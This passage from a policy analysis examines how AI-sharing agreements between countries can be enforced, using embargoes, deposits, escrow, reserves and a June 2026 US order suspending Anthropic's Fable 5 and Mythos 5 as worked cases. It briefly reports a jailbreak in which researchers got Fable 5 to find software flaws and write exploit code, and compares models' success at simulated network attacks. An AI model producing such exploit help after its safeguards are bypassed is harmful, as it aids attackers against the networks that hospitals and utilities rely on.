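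An embargo also loses force as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Suppose that a dangerous model takes 27,000 chips to train today, and that an expelled recipient still has 1,000. If the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, the recipient will have enough after three years:

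27,000 / 3³ = 1,000.

The embargo would have delayed the recipient by three years, or less if it smuggled in more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already made chip controls unreliable on their own. It proposes also limiting who can use frontier models through the cloud and what they can ask. Combining these controls would make them harder to evade, but they would have little effect on a recipient that has its own weights and chips.

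### Would the provider carry out its threat?

A recipient will discount a threat if carrying it out would hurt the provider more than overlooking the breach. Suppose that cutting off a country costs the provider's companies $1 billion in sales. The provider gains from the punishment only if overlooking the breach would do it more harm than that, for instance because other recipients would start breaking their terms too. It loses little by punishing a small customer, but it may hesitate to punish a large one, whose breaches could do the most damage.

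A government that orders a cut-off usually does not bear the lost revenue. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost customers because of a US government order in June 2026 and was soon trying to get it reversed. Governments are readier to order cut-offs when companies bear the loss, but those companies then have reason to lobby against the orders.

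The order showed that the United States could cut off foreign users and would do so despite the cost to one of its leading companies. It applied even to allies that had broken no agreement, so it gave foreign countries no evidence that complying with the terms would preserve their access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, adds that the order conflicted with the administration's aim of exporting American AI.

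The bond is weaker when a recipient thinks the provider might cut it off even if it complies. Suppose a recipient with a fast-ageing copy sees a one in four chance each year that the provider will end the arrangement for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Continued compliance is then worth about 27.9 to the recipient instead of 50, even counting the last copy it would keep, and the bond drops from 17.6 to about 6.6. A provider that cuts off compliant recipients therefore makes it harder to deter others from breaking the terms.

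Competitors reduce the threat further. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three as responses to the order. Large models take much longer than a few days to train, so the developers had presumably finished most of the work before the order and used the order as publicity. The releases still matter for enforcement because they gave customers alternatives when they needed them.

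How much these alternatives weaken the threat depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on average. Suppose again that a model loses 60 per cent of its value with each year of age. A free model four months behind is then worth about 7.4 a year to a recipient whose service access was worth 10. The recipient therefore loses much less if its access is cut off, and the bond falls from 25 to about 6.6. With an alternative seven months behind, the bond would be about 10.4, barely enough to deter a breach worth 10.

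The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did about twenty times. A government that uses American models to find weaknesses in its own networks would therefore lose more from a cut-off than one that uses them to answer tax questions.

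Switching also takes time and money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers on OpenRouter make about half of their eventual move to better models within five and a half weeks. Companies with large contracts are probably slower, because they have to test a replacement before relying on it. A cut-off can therefore cause serious short-term disruption even when a good alternative exists, but customers who have already switched have less to fear from the next threat. CEPA, an American research institute, writes that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers after the ban.

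Few suppliers could replace American chips. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei was making too few AI chips to meet Chinese demand, was not exporting any, and did not expect to match Nvidia's H200 before late 2027. For most recipients, the threat to withhold chips was therefore stronger than the threat to withhold a model. The threat to withhold chips was weaker against China, which discouraged its companies from buying the H200 so that domestic suppliers could grow. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) mentions a strong Chinese model from June 2026 that its developer reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

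The US government has also given itself a financial reason to keep allowing the sales. When it relaxed its controls on the H200, it put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House. Stopping the sales would now deprive the US Treasury of revenue as well as Nvidia of customers.

Providers can make their threats more believable by punishing minor breaches lightly, because a recipient is more likely to believe that a provider will slow its service for a week than cut it off completely. They can also agree not to take on a customer that another provider has suspended. Such solidarity can easily fail, as it did when France agreed to fuel Tarapur, and an agreement among American and allied companies would do little if the recipient could download a Chinese model.

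A cash deposit would avoid the problem of lost sales. If the recipient forfeits a deposit *D* when the provider proves a breach, the condition for compliance becomes

*m* < *p*(*A* − *K* + *D*).

In the slow-ageing case, where the promise of later models was too weak, a deposit of about 5.7 would deter a breach worth 10. The provider could keep selling to the recipient and would lose nothing by collecting the money. But if the provider keeps the deposit, it profits from finding a breach, so the recipient would want a neutral party to hold the money and judge the evidence.

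## Holding the provider country to its promise

A provider that breaks an agreement usually loses much less than a recipient that does, because the provider still owns the model and the machines that run it. The recipient can lose its access, its supply of chips or its deposit. This imbalance may also grow as the provider's lead lengthens.

### Why a stronger country cannot easily bind itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement could leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that expects to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise later. A weaker country may therefore fight early to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a few years. This can happen even when neither government misjudges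 the other.

A promise to share AI can fail for the same reason. Suppose that an ally's own frontier programme is worth 4 a year for ten years, or 40 in all, and that access to the provider's models is worth 10 a year. The provider offers ten years of access if the ally gives up its programme. If the provider keeps its word, the ally gains 100 − 40 = 60. But the ally expects the provider to stop sharing after *k* years, when it no longer needs allies, and by then the abandoned programme will be too far behind to restart. The ally should accept only if

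10 × *k* > 40,

which means more than four years of access. If it thinks the provider will become dominant in three years, it refuses. The provider loses too, because it wanted the ally to stop, so it would benefit from a way to tie its own hands.

A provider country will share its model as long as it would lose more by breaking its promise, in sales, chip supplies and diplomatic support, than it would gain by keeping the model to itself. As its lead grows, the model becomes more valuable to keep and the provider needs its partners less. A government that sincerely promises to share today could therefore have good reason to break that promise in five years, perhaps under a different president.

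### Leverage through dependence

The arrangements that are easiest to enforce on recipients also leave them most exposed to withdrawal. In the previous section's calculation, the provider deterred a breach by threatening to take away *A* − *K*, the value of continued access minus the value of any copy the recipient would keep. A recipient that has done nothing wrong loses the same amount if the provider cuts it off. With the earlier numbers, the loss is 50 under service access, about 35 for a recipient with a fast-ageing copy of the weights, and about 14 for one with a slow-ageing copy.

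In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how governments use this kind of dependence. International networks for payments and data tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, and suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear deal, although European governments still supported it.

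Service access offers both kinds of leverage. Anthropic, for example, required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days to catch misuse, so a foreign ministry's requests would stay on an American company's servers for a month. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use AI sharing to pressure weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests. Farrell and Newman say that a government needs suitable domestic laws and institutions to exploit a hub. In June 2026 the US government showed it had a legal tool that worked within hours.

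### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models remained available.

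The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

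Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed a useful model without removing the danger. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result.

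Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but this one was broader than any before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

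Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's request is an export, because the user never receives the weights or source code and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, particularly for weights. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. Even a strong legal case would do little for a hospital that loses access to its model in an evening and has to wait months for a ruling.

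### The trusted-partners talks

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked with American representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a plan for wider access. The United States would let selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models, according to diplomatic sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The allies were partly trying to regain access they had before the order, when Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, so they could search their systems for vulnerabilities.

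The allies based their case on mutual dependence. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, The National (2026) reported. The French government worried that allies could not properly protect their energy, water and health networks without the models, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney instead said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that countries needed to "build out and diversify", according to Chan's (2026) *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

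The G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), but the promise gave no ally a right to a model. The "trusted" organisations that the US government allowed to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June were more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

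The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick's letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still asking the government to let more of its domestic and foreign partners use Mythos 5. In practice, allies' access therefore depended on American permission, given case by case.

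The order showed that the United States can cut off its allies, but it is only weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce them. None of these reports mentions a demand on a foreign government, and American customers lost access to the models too. Still, allied leaders had to raise the matter at a summit within days, and a government that depends on a service may make concessions before anyone threatens it.

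### Allies, testers and the most capable models

The dispute continued among members of NATO, whose leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Their promise to defend one another does not entitle them to one another's software. European governments wanted models that could find security flaws, but only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can use any capability available to their adversaries if they move first. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies were demanding access while building their own defence AI, but that the official programme would barely mention the subject.

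In September, even Britain lost some of its access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to American organisations.

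The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, which is consistent with the official's account if the Americans went first each time. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). It is unclear whether British objections, completed American tests or something else led to the reversal.

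Developers gave the institute access voluntarily, so Britain had no contractual right to it. The institute's useful work for the companies did not protect that access. The request also affected one of the few foreign bodies able to check an American claim that a model is too dangerous to share.

### What a guarantee has to do

A guarantee can give the provider more to lose by withdrawing, or it can leave the recipient better off if the provider withdraws. The drawback of the second approach is that it helps a recipient that broke the rules as much as one that followed them, unless someone can tell the two apart.

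| Guarantee | Who would act against a leading power | Does it also shelter a recipient that broke the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a notice period | Courts, mainly the provider's own | Not if the treaty allows punishment for breaches |
| Equity | Other shareholders | Yes, unless it forfeits its shares |
| Data centres on allied soil | The host government | Yes |
| Weights in escrow | Whoever holds the weights | Not if the holder judges correctly |
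| Leverage over chip supply | Governments in the supply chain | Only if they take its side |
| Second supplier | Nobody needs to | Yes |
| International reserve | The body that owns it | Not if it applies its conditions |

### Treaties and shares

International courts have little power over a leading state. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Trade law has a similar weakness. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled that national security did not justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States refused to remove them.

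The provider country's own courts are more promising, because its officials usually obey them. But in American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years, but a law passed in 1978 led it to stop. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A treaty on AI access would need a statute giving foreign customers the right to sue, and Congress could repeal that statute.

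A notice period asks less of the courts, because the provider can still leave. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that customers on OpenRouter make half of their eventual move to better models within five and a half weeks gives a rough idea of its value. If customers switched at the same pace after a notice of withdrawal, the share of the move they could complete in 90 days, or 12.9 weeks, would be

1 − 0.5^(12.9/5.5) ≈ 80 per cent.

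Hospitals and ministries would probably need a longer notice period. The provider could still switch off its servers before the period ended, but that would publicly break an explicit promise, which could make other customers leave.

Equity is a better way to share profits than to secure supply. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening, and a foreign government that owned a tenth of the company could not have prevented that. If customers then left and the shares lost value, that government would lose money as well as access. Foreign ownership could help indirectly if investors in the provider country lobbied against a cut-off that hurt them too, but the provider country's government may not listen if it believes its security is at stake.

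### Data centres, escrow and chips

A data centre in the host country is a more tangible guarantee than a treaty because the host's police can take control of it. If the site holds 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the provider is leaving $3 billion of property in the host's hands. After a seizure, the host might be able to run an open-weight model on the chips, but not the provider's encrypted one. The operator also still has to obey its home government, so an American company running machines in Germany would have to follow an American export order.

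Escrow would also give the recipient the model. Software companies already use escrow arrangements in which a neutral firm holds a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI provider could likewise deposit the weights of each shared model with a neutral body, which would release them if the provider withdrew access without good cause. The body would have to keep the weights outside the provider's territory or split the decryption key among several countries, as some joint-ownership plans propose.

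The main attraction of escrow is that only honest recipients should get the copy. Under service access, with the fast-ageing copy from before, an honest recipient that was cut off would lose about 35 instead of 50. If the neutral body mistakenly released the weights to one rule-breaker in ten, the bond that deters breaches would be

0.5 × (50 − 0.1 × 14.7) ≈ 24.3,

barely below the 25 without escrow. The recipient would need enough chips to run the model, and the provider would have to accept another site from which thieves could steal it. Escrow also covers only models that the provider has already deposited. A provider that became dominant could stop making deposits, though a missed deposit would at least warn the recipients. It could also deposit a weaker model and secretly keep a better one, which recipients can hardly detect.

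Allies in the chip supply chain have real leverage too, because they could withhold chips or lithography machines. But the provider can cut off access to a model in an evening, whereas an embargo on new machines would leave every existing chip running and take a year or more to slow the provider down. Many of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo would hurt other allies first. The United States could also retaliate, because the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on American military support.

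This leverage will probably shrink as TSMC makes more advanced chips in Arizona. Allies that want to trade it for guarantees therefore have reason to do so soon, and to ask for something lasting, such as a deposit of model weights, rather than another promise.

### Second suppliers and a reserve

A recipient with a second supplier can switch if the first cuts it off, so it does not need a court or neutral body to enforce anything. But the two suppliers must be independent of each other. If each has a 10 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If both companies obey the same government, and half of the orders against one also cover the other, the chance is 5 per cent. A European bank that had planned to move from Mythos 5 to GPT-5.6 in June would have found that the US government was restricting both.

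Canada announced a plan in June 2026 to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Earlier European attempts at independence have had mixed results. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a company for trading with Iran outside the dollar system. European businesses feared American penalties for using it, and it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The Galileo satellite navigation system was delayed but now works without American permission.

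Satellite navigation also shows that a provider can give up some of its power to withhold a service. The United States used to deliberately degrade the Global Positioning System (GPS) signal for civilians. President Clinton ended this in 2000, and in 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. The prospect of Galileo may have encouraged the decision, since customers who distrusted GPS would soon have another choice. The United States can still jam the signal in a war zone, so it gave up less power than a country that transfers a model's weights.

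The closest precedent for a reserve is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for it, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The fuel arrived in late 2019. A country can buy some at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must also accept inspections of all its nuclear material and have no unresolved finding of diversion against it. The agency's board approved these conditions in advance, so the director general can apply them without a new political vote.

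The fuel bank helps honest recipients without rewarding cheats, and the suppliers have already handed over the fuel. But the bank still depends on its host's powerful neighbours. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

An AI reserve could consist of computing time and models that an international body holds for countries whose access has been cut off. It would be harder to maintain than a uranium reserve because AI chips, unlike uranium, do not keep for decades. A reserve of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and if chips lose a quarter of their value each year, replacing the first year's loss would cost $75 million. The reserve could support hospitals and power companies through an emergency but could not replace a whole country's commercial service. The body could stock open-weight models immediately, but it would need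 the provider's consent to add closed ones. A provider might agree because the reserve would hold a limited amount of computing power and refuse countries that had broken the rules.

### Withdrawing a dangerous model without coercion

No responsible provider can promise never to withdraw a model. After release, testers may find that it helps people make weapons, or criminals may find a jailbreak first. In its June statement, Anthropic itself supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A 90-day notice period would be reckless if a model were helping attackers shut down hospitals. An agreement therefore needs an emergency exception, although the provider could abuse it.

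One safeguard is **equal treatment**, under which the provider country could suspend a model abroad only if it also suspended it at home. Suppose that domestic use is worth 20 a month to the provider country, pressure on foreign governments is worth 3, and a dangerous model would cause expected harm of 50. Suspending the model for everyone would be worthwhile if it were dangerous, but not if the only aim were coercion. The June order resulted in equal treatment by accident, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The safeguard stopped working after 26 June, when American organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign ones. It would also be weak if the provider country's intelligence agencies could secretly keep using a suspended model.

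An agreed severity scale would make it harder to use a minor flaw as a pretext for suspension. With industry partners, Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are for others to find. If each criterion were scored from 0 to 3 and suspension required a total of 8, the June jailbreak would score at most 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 on Anthropic's account, which holds that it was narrow and added nothing beyond other models. On Sacks's account it would probably have scored higher. A scale can narrow such a dispute, but someone other than the company and the government has to examine the evidence. The British institute could do this only if the provider country had no power to suspend its access.

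**Time limits** would stop an emergency suspension from becoming permanent. A suspension might lapse after 14 days unless a joint panel of experts confirmed the danger. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June. During the suspension, the provider could be required to keep an older model running, as Anthropic did. If the provider ignored the panel, the neutral body could release a deposited copy of an earlier model but should never release the model under investigation.

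The American official's concern in September was who should get a model first, which requires a different rule. A government has a legitimate interest in a head start if it uses the new model to repair its own systems before others get it. But its allies also need time for repairs before attackers can download a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a 30-day head start would leave allies at least five months, while a six-month head start would leave them a month at most.
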